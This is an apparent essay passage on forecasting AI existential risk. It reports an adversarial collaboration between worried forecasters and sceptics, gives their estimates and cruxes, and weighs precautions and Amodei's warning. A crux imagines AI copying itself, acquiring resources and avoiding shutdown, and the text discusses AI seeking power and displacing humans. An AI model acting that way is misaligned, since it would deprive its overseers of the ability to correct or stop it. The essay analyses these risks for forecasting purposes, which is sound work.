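One alternative to averaging is to have the two sides find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The project was a response to complaints that participants in the 2022 tournament hadn't engaged seriously with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Members of opposing groups had video calls every two weeks, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, events that would change their minds.

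The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
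| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups changed their estimates very little, and the sceptics' arguments caused little of the worried group's fall from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

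Such stubbornness isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars who had completed joint projects with their academic opponents. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike the AI forecasters, who could only argue, these scholars could run experiments together.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics thought such a finding was about 1% likely. It would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but their estimate would hardly change without it.

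The two sides were also uncertain about different things. The questions most likely to change the worried group's views were mostly about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics would look for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if those peers notice new evidence, but it also suggests that the members of each camp don't think independently of one another.

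Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries to displace people. If they had spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100. That is about nineteen times their final figure for existential catastrophe, though the 30% also covers milder outcomes, such as a large and lasting fall in well-being.

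The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A listener can ask which comparison seems closer to AI, since averaging the two groups' forecasts won't settle the disagreement.

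### Believing a warning and acting on it

Someone can give a warning little weight in her beliefs and still act on it. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect, because a fire would cost so much. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 30 million deaths on average. A measure that cut this risk by a tenth would save 3 million lives on average. Even at $100,000 per life, far less than American regulators normally use, the measure would be worth up to $300 billion.

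Some sceptics in the debate reasoned this way. One thought policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

That is true of precautions with small downsides, but not of those with large ones. Suppose a long pause in AI development would also cut the risk by a tenth, but would delay medical advances that could have saved 10 million people. At a risk of 0.38%, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented. At 25%, it would save 200 million people on average. The lives saved and lost would be equal at a risk of 1.25%, so people who accept the same reasoning can disagree about the pause if their forecasts differ.

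Multiplying probabilities by losses leads to strange results when the probabilities are tiny. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 with a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless we give him five dollars. However little we believe him, he can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Doctorow makes a related objection when he calls fear of AI a "Pascal's wager".

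The objection doesn't apply to a 0.38% risk, since people take precautions against much less likely dangers every day. Vasco Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year is a better test. It amounts to 800 deaths a year on average, which would justify about as much effort as other hazards of that size. But if we also count, say, ten million billion people who might live in the future, the same estimate amounts to a billion lives a year and outweighs almost everything else. The conclusion then depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate. We also couldn't be confident that a precaution would lower such a small risk. For example, a pause might let a less careful developer take the lead.

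### Amodei's 25%

Amodei gave no date or definition with his forecast, so nobody will ever be able to score it. He probably didn't mean the number to be exact.

His incentives point both ways. We wouldn't learn much from a bet, because without a deadline nobody could work out fair odds. Bond yields and share prices can show only whether investors share his fear. The questions on the prediction platforms are about extinction, while his "really, really badly" may include disasters that most people would survive.

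His decision to run Anthropic fits a sincere belief without proving one. The company's share filing doesn't help, because it gave no probability.

His record of predicting AI progress is mixed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too early for the industry as a whole, although he later said it had happened at Anthropic. Because the prediction was about the speed of AI progress, it is weak evidence of how well he judges AI's danger.

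By Goldman's tests, he has real expertise and a large financial interest, and other experts disagree about whether he is right. A listener might therefore assume that half the people in his position would say something similar whatever they believed. If his were the first warning she heard, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and her estimate of the chance that the risk is high would rise from 5% to about 7%.

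Most listeners have already heard Hinton and Hubinger. Hubinger works for Amodei, and all three men know the same arguments, so a ratio of about 1.2 seems more reasonable for a listener whose 5% estimate already takes Hinton and Hubinger into account. Her estimate would then rise to about 6%, and the probability she gives to a catastrophe would rise from 2.5% to 2.7%.

She shouldn't simply average his number with the tournament's, because the tournament's figures are for extinction by 2100 and his is for something vaguer with no deadline. The result would also depend on the method. Combining his 25% with the tournament's 0.38% and 3% gives a mean of 9.5%, a geometric mean of odds of 3.3% and a median of 3%.

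Hearing Amodei probably shouldn't change what she does, either. Even if "really, really badly" meant that everyone would die, both 2.5% and 2.7% are above the 1.25% at which the pause in the earlier example becomes worthwhile. She therefore had reason to support the pause before she heard him.
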